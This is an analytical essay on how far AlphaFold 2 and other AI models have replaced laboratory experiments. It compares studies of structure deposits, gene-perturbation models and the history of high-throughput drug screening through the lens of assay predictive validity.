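The related sequences provide most of the information. *Starting at Go* (2023) explains that amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together during evolution, even if they are far apart in the chain. Suppose position 12 has a positive charge and position 80 a negative one, and in species where position 12 has become negative, position 80 has become positive. The two probably attract each other in the folded protein. Hundreds of such clues can determine the shape.

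Evolution has in effect run a huge number of experiments on each protein family, and only the variants that worked have survived. AlphaFold 2 therefore depends on interpreting existing data as well as on prediction. It is less accurate for proteins with few known relatives.

The network learned from the structures in the Protein Data Bank how to turn these clues into shapes. The team then used it to predict the structures of about 350,000 other sequences, kept the confident predictions, and trained a new network on both these and the real structures. Adding the predictions made the new network considerably more accurate.

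### The test in 2020

Since 1994, a competition called CASP has tested structure prediction every two years. Teams predict structures that experimenters have solved but not yet published, so nobody can fit a model to the answers. The main score runs from 0 to 100 and measures how much of the predicted protein is close to its true position. Organisers had long treated a score of 90 as equivalent to an experimental result. According to Hill and Stein, the winners' average score rarely exceeded 40 through 2016. The first AlphaFold reached nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 reached nearly 90 in 2020.

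In the 2020 test, AlphaFold 2's median error for the protein backbone was 0.96 ångströms (Å), or ten-billionths of a metre, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method. Both figures leave out the worst-fitting 5% of each protein. For scale, a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. Jumper and colleagues also tested the model on thousands of proteins whose structures were released after its training data ended, and found a median error of 1.46 Å.

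AlphaFold 2 works almost as well without templates, which are solved structures of similar proteins. But it learned from solved structures, so it could make later experiments unnecessary only because funders had already paid for many earlier ones. Jumper and colleagues put the number of proteins with known structures at around 100,000. At $100,000 each, these would cost $10 billion to determine. They were available in one archive partly because journals have required authors to deposit their structures since the 1990s, and partly because projects such as the Protein Structure Initiative set out to fill gaps in the archive.

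### Comparing predictions with crystals

CASP compares each prediction with a structure that experimenters have built from their data. If the two differ, the error could be in the experimenters' structure. In X-ray crystallography, experimenters fit atoms into a map of where the electrons in a crystal are, and parts of the map can be blurred. *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023) therefore compared predictions for 102 crystal structures directly with the maps.

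Where the predictions disagreed with the experimental structures in the archive, the experimental structures were usually right. They had an average correlation of 0.86 with the maps, compared with 0.56 for the predictions. Bending the predictions to correct long-range distortions raised their correlation only to 0.67. The team had made the maps using AlphaFold predictions but not the archived structures, so any bias in the maps should have favoured the predictions.

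Proteins are flexible, so some disagreement is normal. To measure how much, the team compared pairs of structures in which the same protein had formed two different kinds of crystal. The table shows how far the central carbon atom of each amino acid was from its position in the archived structure or in the other crystal.

| | Median difference (Å) | Share more than 2 Å apart |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction, confidence above 90 | 0.6 | 10% |
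| Prediction, confidence 80 to 90 | 1.1 | 22% |
| Prediction, confidence 70 to 80 | 1.5 | 33% |
| Prediction, confidence below 70 | 3.5 | 77% |
| Same protein in another crystal | 0.3 | 5% |

The confidence score is useful because errors rise steadily as it falls. Even so, the most confident predictions differed from the archived structures about twice as much as two crystals of the same protein differed from each other. The gap was larger for side chains, the parts that distinguish one amino acid from another. Among amino acids with a confidence of at least 70, 7% of the predicted side chains were clearly incompatible with the map, compared with 2% for another crystal of the same protein. The rate was also 7% for the amino acids that crystallographers had singled out in their papers as important, so the errors were not confined to unimportant parts of the protein.

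These proteins were easier to predict than most. The confidence score was above 90 for 86% of their amino acids, compared with only 36% of the amino acids in human proteins. Many of the low scores probably belong to stretches that have no fixed shape for an experiment to find. Still, prediction-powered inference can't use the average error in the 102 crystals as a correction for all human proteins, because proteins that crystallise well are not a random sample.

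Whether an error in a predicted structure matters depends on the question. A biologist comparing distantly related proteins can use a prediction in place of an experiment, because the proteins differ by 2 or 3 Å and a typical error of 1 Å hardly affects the conclusion. The same error can mislead a chemist who wants to know how a drug fits into a pocket, so for the chemist the prediction may be only a hypothesis. AlphaFold 2 also leaves out drugs, metal ions and other molecules that bind to a protein and can change its shape. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, includes many of these.

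### Did experimenters stop measuring?

In July 2021, DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's code and about 365,000 predicted structures. A year later, the free database covered over 200 million proteins. Experimenters add about 25,000 structures a year to the Protein Data Bank. At that rate, measuring 200 million would take around 8,000 years. Almost all of the predictions are therefore of structures that nobody was going to measure, so they can't count as experiments saved.

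To see whether predictions replaced experiments, Hill and Stein counted the structures researchers deposited between 2017 and early 2024, excluding duplicates and proteins of the Covid-19 virus. The rate of deposits did not fall after the July 2021 release. Researchers collected the data for more than 60% of the latest structures after the release, so they were not just finishing old projects. Leading journals also kept publishing new structures at about the same rate.

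Hill and Stein also found little sign that experimenters had moved to proteins that AlphaFold 2 predicts badly. The average confidence score of the proteins studied fell by one point, while scores typically vary by more than ten. However, they note that another economist, Qian, found a shift away from very well-predicted proteins within narrow classes. A small amount of replacement may therefore not show up in the overall figures.

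Protein structure prediction changed how crystallographers solve structures. An X-ray detector records how strong the scattered waves are but not their phases (the positions of their peaks and troughs), and computing the structure requires both. Crystallographers usually take the structure of a similar protein as a first guess and use it to estimate the phases, a method called molecular replacement. Before AlphaFold 2, this worked only if somebody had already solved the structure of a similar protein.

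Crystallographers soon began to use predictions as the first guess. Among proteins with no detectable similarity to any solved one, the share of structures solved by molecular replacement rose from just under 50% to about 70%. By early 2024, more than half of the molecular-replacement structures without a close solved relative started from an AlphaFold prediction, compared with about 10% of those with one. *AlphaFold two years on* (2024) reports cases where predictions worked after every template from the archive had failed.

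These predictions did replace some measurements. Terwilliger and colleagues solved 102 crystal structures again, starting from predictions. The crystallographers who first solved them had found the phases from an additional X-ray signal, which certain atoms in the crystal produce. Terwilliger and colleagues worked without that signal, but they still needed the crystals and the ordinary X-ray data, which showed where the predictions were wrong.

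There are two main explanations for why people still measure protein structures. One is that experiments answer questions that predictions don't, such as what shape a protein takes when it binds a particular drug. The other is that structural biologists have spent years learning to measure structures and may keep doing so even when a prediction would do. The steady rate of publication in leading journals favours the first explanation, but doesn't rule out the second, because editors and referees often come from the same field.

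### Why studies of AlphaFold's effect disagree

Other studies report much larger effects on experimental work. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, found that researchers who build on AlphaFold 2 submit 45% to 49% more experimental structures, and that these structures tend to be more novel. Both work at the Innovation Growth Lab, which received support from Google DeepMind for the study but says it kept full control of the methods and the report.

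*AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026), a preprint in a repository at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, measures how widely experimenters use AlphaFold 2. Of the structures deposited in 2024, 20.5% are linked to papers that cite it. The share of projects that target a new kind of protein had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year, but the decline stopped after AlphaFold 2 was released.

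Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, found nearly the opposite for unsolved proteins. Experimenters did more work on proteins that AlphaFold 2 predicts well, but mainly on ones with structures that were already known. The number of proteins solved for the first time did not increase.

| Study | What it compares | Result for experimental structures |
|---|---|---|
| Hill and Stein | All deposits before and after July 2021 | Almost no change |
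| Ampudia Vicente and Richardson | Researchers who build on AlphaFold 2 and other structural biologists | 45% to 49% more among users |
| Sun and colleagues | Share of new kinds of protein with its earlier trend | 4.4 percentage points above the trend by late 2024 |
| Mohnen and Gans | Proteins with full and with no usable prediction | 41% more deposits, but no rise in first structures |

The results for users and for the whole field can both be right. Suppose AlphaFold 2 caused its users to deposit 47% more structures, and those users account for 20.5% of all deposits. For every 100 structures deposited now, users would have deposited about 14 without the model (20.5/1.47) instead of 20.5. The total would have been 93.5, so the model would have raised it by only 7%. A change of that size would be hard to see in figures that vary from quarter to quarter. Hill and Stein do describe the rate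 after the release as unchanged "if not slightly higher".

But the 47% may not be an effect of the model at all. Productive laboratories with good equipment may both adopt new tools sooner and deposit more structures. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched users with similar non-users to reduce this problem, but acknowledge they can't rule it out. They also identify users by citations, but a researcher can cite a model without relying on it. The field-wide comparison doesn't depend on who adopted the model, but it can't separate the effect of AlphaFold 2 from the effects of other changes after 2021, such as laboratories reopening after the pandemic.

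Mohnen and Gans compare proteins with one another in the same years, which removes changes that affect all proteins equally. Their 41% figure therefore does not show whether total deposits changed. If deposits fell from 100 to 90 for badly predicted proteins and rose from 100 to 110 for well-predicted ones, the second group would be 22% ahead but the total would be unchanged. The 41% is also a comparison between two extremes. Most proteins have good predictions, and the difference between the best-covered and worst-covered quarters is 14%.

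The dispute over new proteins depends partly on what counts as new. Sun and colleagues group proteins that share at least 70% of their sequence, so a protein 60% identical to a solved one counts as new. Mohnen and Gans measure the distance to the nearest solved protein, and would treat the same protein as close to a solved one. They found that good predictions made first structures more likely for proteins near a solved relative and less likely for distant ones. Experimenters could therefore be solving more proteins that Sun and colleagues count as new while neglecting those least similar to any solved protein.

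This probably doesn't resolve all of the disagreement. Sun and colleagues assume that the earlier decline would have continued in a straight line, which nobody can check. Mohnen and Gans found that part of the fall in first structures had begun before AlphaFold 2 came out. They also studied only proteins in a curated database before 2017, whereas Sun and colleagues included all proteins in the archive.

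The kinds of structure that people measure have also changed. Mohnen and Gans report more structures of known proteins in new shapes or bound to other molecules, and fewer with folds that nobody had seen before. The shift makes sense if experimenters use predictions for the basic shape and measure what the predictions leave out. It could also affect future models, because the archive will contain more examples of binding but fewer from unexplored kinds of protein.

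### Effects on biology and drug discovery

Many biologists use protein structures without ever measuring one. Without a prediction, they would often have no structure at all. Andrea Pauli's group, for example, had found a protein called Bouncer on zebrafish eggs that is essential for fertilisation, but did not know how it recognises sperm. AlphaFold predictions helped the group hypothesise that three sperm proteins join together to bind Bouncer. One of them, Tmem81, had no known structure and no known role in reproduction. The group then confirmed the hypothesis with experiments. The predictions helped the group choose an experiment but did not replace any.

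Hill and Stein tested whether this happens more widely. Only about 8% of the 570,000 proteins in a curated database had an experimental structure before AlphaFold 2. The predictions added little for those proteins, so they make a useful comparison group. After the release, papers about proteins that had lacked an experimental structure increased by 16% to 25% relative to papers about proteins that had one, and by 35% to 40% by 2024. These counts exclude papers that report structures.

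The solved proteins had at least nine times as many papers on average to begin with as the unsolved ones, so Hill and Stein compared growth rates instead of numbers of papers. They found that the two groups had grown at similar rates before 2021. Papers about unsolved proteins were also about 50% more likely to cite AlphaFold 2, which supports the idea that the model caused the shift. However, only about 2% of all the papers cited it, so either many biologists use the predictions without citing them, or something else explains part of the increase.

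Early drug discovery shows no such increase. Chemists usually begin by testing whether small molecules bind to a protein involved in a disease. Hill and Stein counted published results of these tests and found no significant shift towards proteins whose structures were previously unsolved. The estimate is imprecise, and drug companies keep many of their results private, so the study could have missed an effect. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found that papers linked to AlphaFold 2 are about twice as likely as other structural biology papers to be cited in clinical articles. But researchers who used AlphaFold 2 did not receive more clinical citations overall, and a citation does not mean that anyone has developed a drug.

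The lack of an effect is not surprising, because chemists need evidence that a protein contributes to a disease before they look for a drug that binds to it, and the protein's shape alone doesn't provide that. Biologists have to disable the protein in cells or animals and see what happens. Hill and Stein found that papers on the role in disease of proteins whose structures were previously unsolved have increased since about 2023, so drug research on these proteins may follow.

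### A harder target: switching off genes

Biologists also want to predict what happens inside a cell when they switch off a gene. They usually study this by switching off many genes, each in a different group of cells, and measuring how active all the other genes become. Humans have about 20,000 genes that code for proteins, which makes about 200 million pairs that could be switched off together, so nobody can test every combination. A good model could predict the results for the combinations that haven't been tested.

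*Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* (2023) introduced an early deep-learning model for this task. On genes missing from its training data, the model beat the methods its developers compared it with. One assumed that switching off a gene changes nothing, and another passed the effect along an estimated network of genes.

Later tests used better baselines and reached a different conclusion. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared seven deep-learning models with deliberately simple methods. Five were foundation models, which developers first train on large collections of data from many kinds of cell. None outperformed the simple methods, whether the experimenters had changed one gene or two. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning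 algorithms* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025), an independent study at the drug company Pfizer, also found that a simple method did better than the leading deep models.

One of these simple methods makes the same prediction whichever gene the biologists switched off. It predicts that each gene's activity will equal its average across all the altered cells in the training data. *Systema* (2025) tested this method on ten datasets and found that it performs about as well as established models.

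This works because cells respond in similar ways to many different changes. Suppose the shared response accounts for 70% of the variation in how gene activity changes, and the remaining 30% is specific to the gene that was switched off. A method that predicts only the shared response will have a correlation of √0.7, or about 0.84, with the true results, but it cannot tell a biologist how the effect of switching off one gene differs from that of another. The baseline that assumes no change misses the shared response, so a model can beat it without learning anything about individual genes.

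*Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* (2026), a review, describes the debate as unresolved. It cites many comparisons in which foundation models fail to beat simple baselines. It also cites several newer ones that use other measures of success, and foundation models do better on some of those measures. As of late 2026, there is no general evidence that these models are accurate enough to replace the experiment. Beating an average on some measures is a much lower standard than the one AlphaFold 2 met at CASP.

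Models may still be good enough to help choose which genes to test, as Edwards and colleagues' AssayFormer does, because the laboratory then measures the chosen genes.

### What AlphaFold 2 had and the gene models lack

The comparisons don't show why the gene models do so poorly, but the two problems differ in several ways that probably matter.

Most proteins that AlphaFold 2 predicts well have one main shape, which depends largely on the protein's sequence. The effect of switching off a gene depends on the type of cell, how long biologists wait before measuring the effect, and what else is happening in the cell. A model given only the gene's name lacks much of the information needed to predict that effect.

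AlphaFold 2 also had far more distinct examples to learn from. It could draw on around 100,000 proteins with known structures, while the two single-gene datasets used to test GEARS covered 1,543 and 1,092 changes. Each dataset includes more than 170,000 cells, but most are repeats of the same changes. Measuring 100 cells with the same gene switched off makes the result for that gene more precise but doesn't add information about other genes.

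AlphaFold 2 also had readily available evidence from evolution about nearly every protein. A protein's evolutionary relatives contain clues to its shape, even if nobody has studied the protein itself. No comparable record exists of what happens to a human cell when each gene is switched off. Geometry helped too, because the distances between amino acids have to fit together in three dimensions. Biologists know of no equally strict rule for how genes affect one another.

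Finally, structure prediction had an agreed test. CASP compared predictions with unpublished structures, and researchers accepted a certain score as equivalent to an experiment, so it was clear in 2020 that a model had reached it. Researchers who predict the effects of genes still disagree about which measure to use, and a model's ranking can depend on which one they choose.

An agreed test would be fairly cheap to set up, but producing the missing examples would cost much more. Switching off each of 20,000 genes in ten types of cell, and measuring the effects at five times, would mean a million combinations. Laboratories would have to run many more experiments before a model trained on the results could make other experiments unnecessary.

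## Which of the three past high-throughput failures lacked

Drug companies have already tried running far more experiments. During the 1990s they built up high-throughput screening, in which robots test hundreds of thousands of compounds in a single assay, yet finding a new drug kept getting more expensive. Anyone who doubts that automated laboratories will speed up science can point to this record. A believer in AI-directed laboratories might reply with this argument:

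1. Mass experimentation disappointed.
2. It disappointed because researchers chose their experiments badly or misread the results.
3. AI chooses experiments and interprets results better than those researchers did.
4. Automation directed by AI will therefore escape the same fate.

The conclusion follows only if AI has improved the kind of choice that went wrong. Choosing better conditions, for example, can't make up for the wrong assay or the wrong question.

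### Did mass experimentation disappoint?

Jack Scannell's *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* reports that the number of new drugs US regulators approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. It halved roughly every nine years. Scannell, a neuroscientist who became an investment analyst, named this trend Eroom's law in 2012. "Eroom" is "Moore" backwards, after Moore's law, the exponential improvement of computer chips.

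Drug discovery tools improved enormously over the same period. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) gives several examples. Combinatorial chemistry makes many compounds at once by joining the same building blocks in different ways. In the 1980s and 1990s, it increased the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year perhaps 800-fold. The cost of screening a library of compounds against a protein has fallen tenfold since the mid-1990s. DNA sequencing has become over a billion times faster since the 1970s.

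This contrast doesn't prove that screening failed. The fall began in 1950, about 40 years before companies adopted high-throughput screening, so something else must have caused most of it. The number of drugs approved each year also held steady at 20 to 30 until about 2010, while spending rose. Scannell attributes much of the trend to causes outside the laboratory. For instance, a new drug has to be better than the cheap generics that doctors already prescribe, and generics now account for over 90% of US prescriptions, up from about a third in 1994. Screening may have helped while such pressures made the overall figures worse.

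Ricardo Macarron and colleagues defend screening in *Impact of high-throughput screening in biomedical research* (2011). They say it is a myth that screening contributed to the decline or stifled creativity, and argue that chemists need it to discover new families of compounds. One success of screening is the HIV drug maraviroc. According to The Scientist's *Coreceptor Kapow*, a screen of around a million compounds produced dozens of hits. Chemists narrowed these to four series of related compounds, two of which formed the basis of the programme that led to the drug.

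The long decline also stopped in about 2010. Annual approvals have roughly doubled since then, but Scannell describes the improvement in approvals per dollar as modest. In a later interview, Lubroth's *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, he calls the trend since 2010 flat. Financial returns remain poor. Genetic Engineering and Biotechnology News reports Deloitte's estimates that drug companies earned 1.2% on their research investment in 2022 and 5.9% in 2024, while raising the money costs them more than 11%.

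Some of the recovery might be a delayed benefit of the new tools. Pammolli (2020) mentions the hypothesis that productivity fell partly because genomics discoveries took time to become drugs. Scannell cites another explanation from Ringel and colleagues (2020), who found that companies had moved towards rare diseases with simple genetic causes. For these diseases, researchers can match the drug, the laboratory model and the patients to the same genetic fault. Each new drug also tends to have fewer eligible patients, so counting approvals overstates the recovery.

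The first step of the argument therefore holds in a weaker form. Experiments became far cheaper, but companies did not get more drugs per dollar.

### How much a better assay is worth

Scannell and Bosley's explanation is that companies ran many more tests, but the tests became worse at predicting what would help patients. They treat drug discovery as a search for rare successes, in which each candidate has a test score and a true usefulness in patients. The test's predictive validity is the correlation between the two.

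Suppose a company tests N compounds and develops the one with the highest score. If scores and usefulness both follow a bell curve, then

expected quality of the winner = r × E(N)

where r is the predictive validity and E(N) is the expected maximum of N random draws from a standard normal distribution. Quality is in standard deviations above the average compound. With a perfect test, r is 1 and the winner is the best compound in the library. With a useless test, r is 0 and the winner is no better on average than a compound picked at random. In between, some of the winner's high score reflects things that do not help patients, so its quality is lower than its score.

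E(N) grows very slowly, from about 3.24 for 1,000 compounds to about 3.85 for 10,000. The table compares several ways for a company to improve its search.

| What the company does | Compounds tested | Predictive validity | Expected quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 1,000 | 0.50 | 1.62 |
| Tests ten times as many | 10,000 | 0.50 | 1.93 |
| Chooses compounds six times as efficiently | 1,000 (worth 6,000) | 0.50 | 1.86 |
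| Uses a better assay | 1,000 | 0.60 | 1.94 |
| Tests ten times as many in a worse assay | 10,000 | 0.40 | 1.54 |

Testing ten times as many compounds helps as much as raising predictive validity from 0.50 to about 0.59. Selection algorithms choose compounds a median of six times as efficiently, which helps as much as raising validity from 0.50 to about 0.57. The last row shows that automation could leave a company worse off: if a faster assay lowers validity from 0.50 to 0.40, testing ten times as many compounds doesn't make up for the loss.

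The trade-off is much steeper for poor assays. A screen of 1,000 compounds with a validity of 0.3 is as good as a screen of a million with a validity of 0.2.

Treating better selection as a larger N may underestimate an algorithm that designs new compounds, because its designs can score higher than anything in the library. But r still multiplies their scores, so a poor assay wastes most of that gain too.

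Scannell and Bosley get similar results when they measure the chance that a chosen candidate succeeds. *Predictive validity in drug discovery*, by Scannell, Bosley and colleagues, gives an example in which one candidate in 1,000 would work in patients. If a company uses a test with a validity of 0.4 to select the top candidate in 10,000, that candidate has a 5% chance of working. Raising the validity to 0.5 doubles the chance to 10%. Without a better test, the company would need to screen about 40 times as many candidates to get the same improvement.

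The model shows that a small fall in validity could have cancelled out a huge rise in throughput, but it doesn't show that validity fell. Companies can rarely measure validity, because they give patients only the candidates that scored well and never learn how the others would have done. Scannell and Bosley suggest why it might have fallen. Good laboratory models of a disease, such as those for excess stomach acid, led to good drugs, which eventually became cheap generics. Companies then had little reason to keep working on those diseases, and moved to ones like Alzheimer's, where the laboratory models are poor. This is plausible, but the evidence is mostly historical examples.

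### Choosing between assays

The same formula can help a laboratory decide whether to pay for a slower test. Suppose the catalyst chemists can afford either 10,000 one-hour tests in glass tubes or 100 month-long runs in a pilot reactor. The tube test has a validity of 0.5 for performance in the factory. E(100) is 2.51, so the reactor will find a better recipe if its validity is above 0.5 × 3.85 / 2.51, or about 0.77, even though each run costs 100 times as much as a tube test.

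Two mediocre assays can also be combined into a fairly good one if they go wrong for different reasons. If each has a validity of 0.5 and their errors are independent, their average score has a validity of 0.63, a larger gain than the company would get from screening ten times as many compounds. If the assays share most of their errors and their scores correlate at 0.8, the average reaches only 0.53. Scannell and Bosley found that requiring candidates to pass a second test can even make the final choice worse if that test largely repeats the first and is only weakly related to success in patients.

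An assay's validity also depends on the disease. The US National Cancer Institute began routinely screening compounds on two types of mouse leukaemia cell in 1955, and switched to 60 types of human cancer cell in 1985. Scannell and colleagues point out that the cells used in such screens divide quickly, whereas many human tumours grow slowly. The resulting drugs helped to cure childhood leukaemias and a few other fast-growing cancers, but most cancers were outside the screens' domain of validity, and the drugs did much less for most patients with advanced cancer.

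### GSK's antibacterial screens

Scientists sequenced the first complete bacterial genome in 1995, which let drug companies search for genes that bacteria need to survive. *Drugs for bad bugs* (David Payne and colleagues, 2007) describes how GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) evaluated more than 300 genes and ran 70 screening campaigns over seven years. Most campaigns looked for compounds that block a single bacterial enzyme.

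The screens produced five leads, which are compounds promising enough for chemists to develop further. That is a success rate of 7%, compared with an industry average of 80% across all diseases, according to Vallance (2014). None of the five became a broad-spectrum drug candidate worth testing in patients. Other companies did no better. Scannell and colleagues cite a count of more than 125 antibacterial screens at 34 companies, and none of those screens led to a credible candidate.

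Gerhard Domagk had done far better in the early 1930s with a few hundred compounds, mostly dyes. He tested them in mice infected with streptococcus, and in 1932 found a dye that protected the mice. It did nothing to bacteria in a dish, because the body has to convert it into its active form. A closely related compound became Prontosil, the first widely used antibacterial drug.

Scannell and colleagues compare the two searches by supposing that Domagk's mice had a validity of 0.8 and the modern screens 0.2. These values are guesses, but they show how large the effect could be. The best of 200 compounds tested in the mice would have an expected quality of 0.8 × 2.75, or 2.2. The best of ten million tested in the modern screens would have 0.2 × 5.3, or about 1.1. Domagk would have needed to test only seven compounds to match the modern result.

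There is a good biological reason to think the modern assays had low validity. A compound that blocks an isolated enzyme in a test tube still has to get into the bacterium, whose membranes keep many chemicals out and whose pumps expel others. A drug that protected Domagk's mice had already overcome these obstacles.

The assay may not have been the only problem. Pfizer ran 62 screens, some on enzymes and some on whole bacterial cells, and Vallance reports that it found four leads, a success rate of 6.5%. If enzyme tests were the only problem, Pfizer should have done noticeably better than GSK. This is only weak evidence, because Vallance doesn't say how many of Pfizer's screens used whole cells.

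The compounds may also have been unsuitable. Lewis (2013), in *Platforms for Antibiotic Discovery*, notes that researchers found most of today's antibiotics between the 1940s and 1960s by screening soil bacteria, but largely gave up on this source because they kept rediscovering known compounds. Companies' screening libraries in the 1990s consisted mainly of compounds unlikely to become antibacterial drugs. Scannell and colleagues doubt that this explains the failure, since Domagk's dyes were not an especially promising collection either. But in the most productive decades, researchers tested natural compounds on live bacteria, so their success doesn't show whether the compounds or the use of live bacteria mattered more.

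The choice of targets may also have been wrong. *Multi-targeting by monotherapeutic antibacterials* observes that successful antibacterial drugs act on several enzymes, or on structures that depend on several genes. This makes it hard for bacteria to become highly resistant through a single mutation. Even a compound that entered the cell and blocked its one target perfectly might soon have stopped working.

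GSK's screens therefore seem to have lacked a good choice of assay, a suitable set of compounds, and probably a good choice of question. Interpretation was not the main problem, since a hit could really block its enzyme and still fail as a drug. An algorithm that selected compounds to maximize the same enzyme scores would have found the same kind of compound with fewer tests. To help more, it would have needed to predict which compounds could enter bacteria, and the enzyme tests provided no data on this.

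### The same robots with a better assay

High-throughput screening has worked well with better assays. Scientists isolated the hepatitis C virus in 1989 but could not grow it reliably in cells, so they had no good way to test drugs against it. About ten years later, Lohmann and colleagues created replicons, shortened versions of the virus's genetic material that copy themselves inside human cells. Researchers could add a firefly gene that makes the cells glow while the replicons are copying themselves.

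Companies then ran high-throughput screens on cells containing replicons. Scannell and colleagues report that replicons were critical to discovering most of the first classes of drugs that act directly on the virus, and to developing all of them. These drugs quickly cure most patients. A replicon is less realistic than a whole virus because it lacks the parts that form the outer shell, but it gives a clear, repeatable signal and includes the copying machinery that the drugs block.

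Unlike GSK's antibacterial programme, maraviroc also had strong human evidence for its target before the screen began. It blocks CCR5, a protein that HIV usually needs to enter cells. People who inherit two broken copies of the CCR5 gene are highly resistant to HIV and otherwise mostly healthy.

The formula predicts these successes. Because r and E(N) multiply, a larger screen adds more when the assay has high validity. A tenfold larger screen raises the expected quality of the winner by 0.49 if validity is 0.8, but by only 0.12 if it is 0.2.

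### Stroke drugs and misread results

Poor interpretation played a larger part in the failure of stroke drugs. A 2007 review counted at least 883 candidate drugs that had shown some benefit in animals. Researchers had tested 97 of them in patients and found clear evidence that two worked, aspirin and the clot-dissolving drug alteplase.

Many of the animal results were less convincing than they looked. Scannell and colleagues list faults in the published studies, including too few animals, researchers who knew when judging the outcome which animals had received the drug, and journals that favoured positive results. A better analyst could have discounted many of these results without running new experiments.

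The assays were also at fault. In 19 animal studies of the drug tirilazad, researchers typically gave it 10 minutes after the stroke began, while patients in the failed human trials typically received it after five hours. The animal models could be informative when the timing was realistic. For example, alteplase works when given up to about three hours after a stroke in mice, and up to about four and a half hours in people.

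### Hand-picked genes and genome-wide scans

In genetics, careful choice did not beat mass experimentation. Until the mid-2000s, geneticists looking for the genes behind a common disease usually picked a few candidates based on what they knew of the biology, then checked whether variants of those genes were more common in patients than in healthy people.

Most of these findings were wrong. In a 2002 literature review, Hirschhorn and colleagues found that only six of the 166 reported associations studied at least three times had held up consistently. In 2019, Border and colleagues tested 18 of the most-studied candidate genes for depression in samples of up to 443,000 people. As a group, these genes were no more strongly associated with depression than genes picked at random.

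Genome-wide association studies replaced this approach. They test hundreds of thousands of variants or more across the whole genome, so geneticists don't have to guess which ones matter. To limit false positives, geneticists accept a result only if chance alone would produce it less than once in 20 million tests. This threshold is the usual 5% divided by the number of independent common variants, which is about a million.

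A calculation with invented numbers shows why the threshold mattered. Suppose one variant in 1,000 affects the disease, and a small study detects 10% of real effects but also reports an effect for 5% of the variants that have none. Only about one in 500 of its positive results will be real. If experts can pick variants ten times as likely to matter, about one in 50 will be real. With the strict threshold, and enough participants to keep the 10% chance of detecting a real effect, over 99.9% of positive results will be real even with no expertise in picking variants.

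Candidate-gene studies therefore lacked both good question choice and strict interpretation, and genome-wide studies corrected both. Genome-wide studies also needed much more data, so greater throughput was part of the solution in this field. A combined analysis of about 9,000 people with depression, published in 2013, found no variant that passed the threshold. Another in 2019, with about 246,000 cases, found 102.

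### The Protein Structure Initiative

The Protein Structure Initiative, a US government programme that ran from 2000 to 2015, developed automated methods for solving protein structures and used them on a large scale. It often picked proteins because they were unlike any already solved, not because biologists were asking about them. In its first five years it cost about $270 million and produced more than 1,100 structures, over 700 of which differed substantially in sequence from known ones.

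Many structural biologists thought this was a poor use of money. Gregory Petsko called it "an idea whose time has gone" in the title of a 2007 article. Critics argued that few biologists had a use for the structures, and that the money would have been better spent on laboratories studying particular biological problems.

Researchers later used the structures as part of the training data for AlphaFold 2. A model that has to predict unfamiliar proteins benefits from varied examples, so picking proteins to fill gaps was sensible for this purpose. The programme had produced useful data about 20 years before any prediction method could make full use of it.

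This doesn't show that the critics were wrong. The programme's structures were a small part of the archive, and AlphaFold 2 might have done almost as well without them. Researchers could check by retraining the model without those structures. Even if the structures made a large difference, that came long after the programme's funders had to decide whether to continue.

### Better choice of targets by people

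If poor choice of assays and questions held drug research back, companies that improved those choices should have done better, and there is some evidence that they have. Choosing a drug target is one way of choosing a question, because the target determines which hypothesis about the disease later experiments will test.

AstraZeneca reviewed its failed projects from 2005 to 2010 and introduced the 5R framework, a checklist for whether a project has the right target, tissue, safety, patients and commercial potential. In the review, 73% of projects with a genetic link between target and disease were still active or had succeeded in phase II, the first serious test of whether a drug works, compared with 43% of other projects. Scannell and Bosley also note the review's finding that judging research teams by how much they produce rather than how well they make decisions can backfire.

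Morgan and colleagues at AstraZeneca reported in 2018 that the share of drug candidates completing phase III, the last stage before approval, had risen from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016. But the company changed many things at once, including the number and type of its projects, and its own staff did the analysis without a comparison group. The checklist may therefore explain only part of the improvement.

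Industry-wide evidence is stronger. Minikel and colleagues (2024) compared thousands of pairs of drug targets and diseases, and found that pairs with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to lead from clinical trials to an approved drug. Scannell and colleagues, citing earlier work, put the figure at about two. They add that evidence from rare single-gene diseases is much more predictive than evidence from genome-wide studies, especially when the inherited condition closely resembles the one the drug is meant to treat.

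These comparisons are observational, and diseases with clear genetic causes may be easier to treat for other reasons, such as more uniform patients. Still, the effect makes biological sense. A person born with a less active version of a protein shows roughly what would happen if a drug blocked that protein for life, so the evidence comes directly from humans. Genetic support also requires no extra screening, because it changes which target a company screens against.

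### Has AI improved the choice that was lacking?

Most measured gains from AI in experiment selection, including the median acceleration factor of 6, are in choosing experimental conditions. The choices that failed in GSK's screens and in the stroke studies were of a different kind.

Scannell worries that AI companies will repeat the industry's mistake. He told Lubroth that some of the first ones used assays that made data easy to collect but did not reflect what matters in human disease. Feeding AI data from poor biological models, he said, only increases "the number of wrong answers you can generate per second". He is more hopeful about companies that start with a realistic assay and use AI to get more out of it, though he advises some of them.

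Scannell had earlier argued that AI would improve productivity only modestly in the near term, because it helps most with chemistry, while the main constraint is the lack of good disease models. AI has become much more capable since then, but part of his argument concerns the data, and no algorithm can recover what an assay didn't measure.

Antibiotic research shows what AI can do when people choose a suitable assay. In 2020, Stokes and colleagues tested 2,335 compounds to see which stopped live bacteria from growing, and trained a neural network on the results. The network identified halicin, a compound developed for diabetes, which later cleared infections in mice. The researchers chose to use live bacteria, which avoided the main weakness of enzyme screens, and AI predicted which untested compounds would work.

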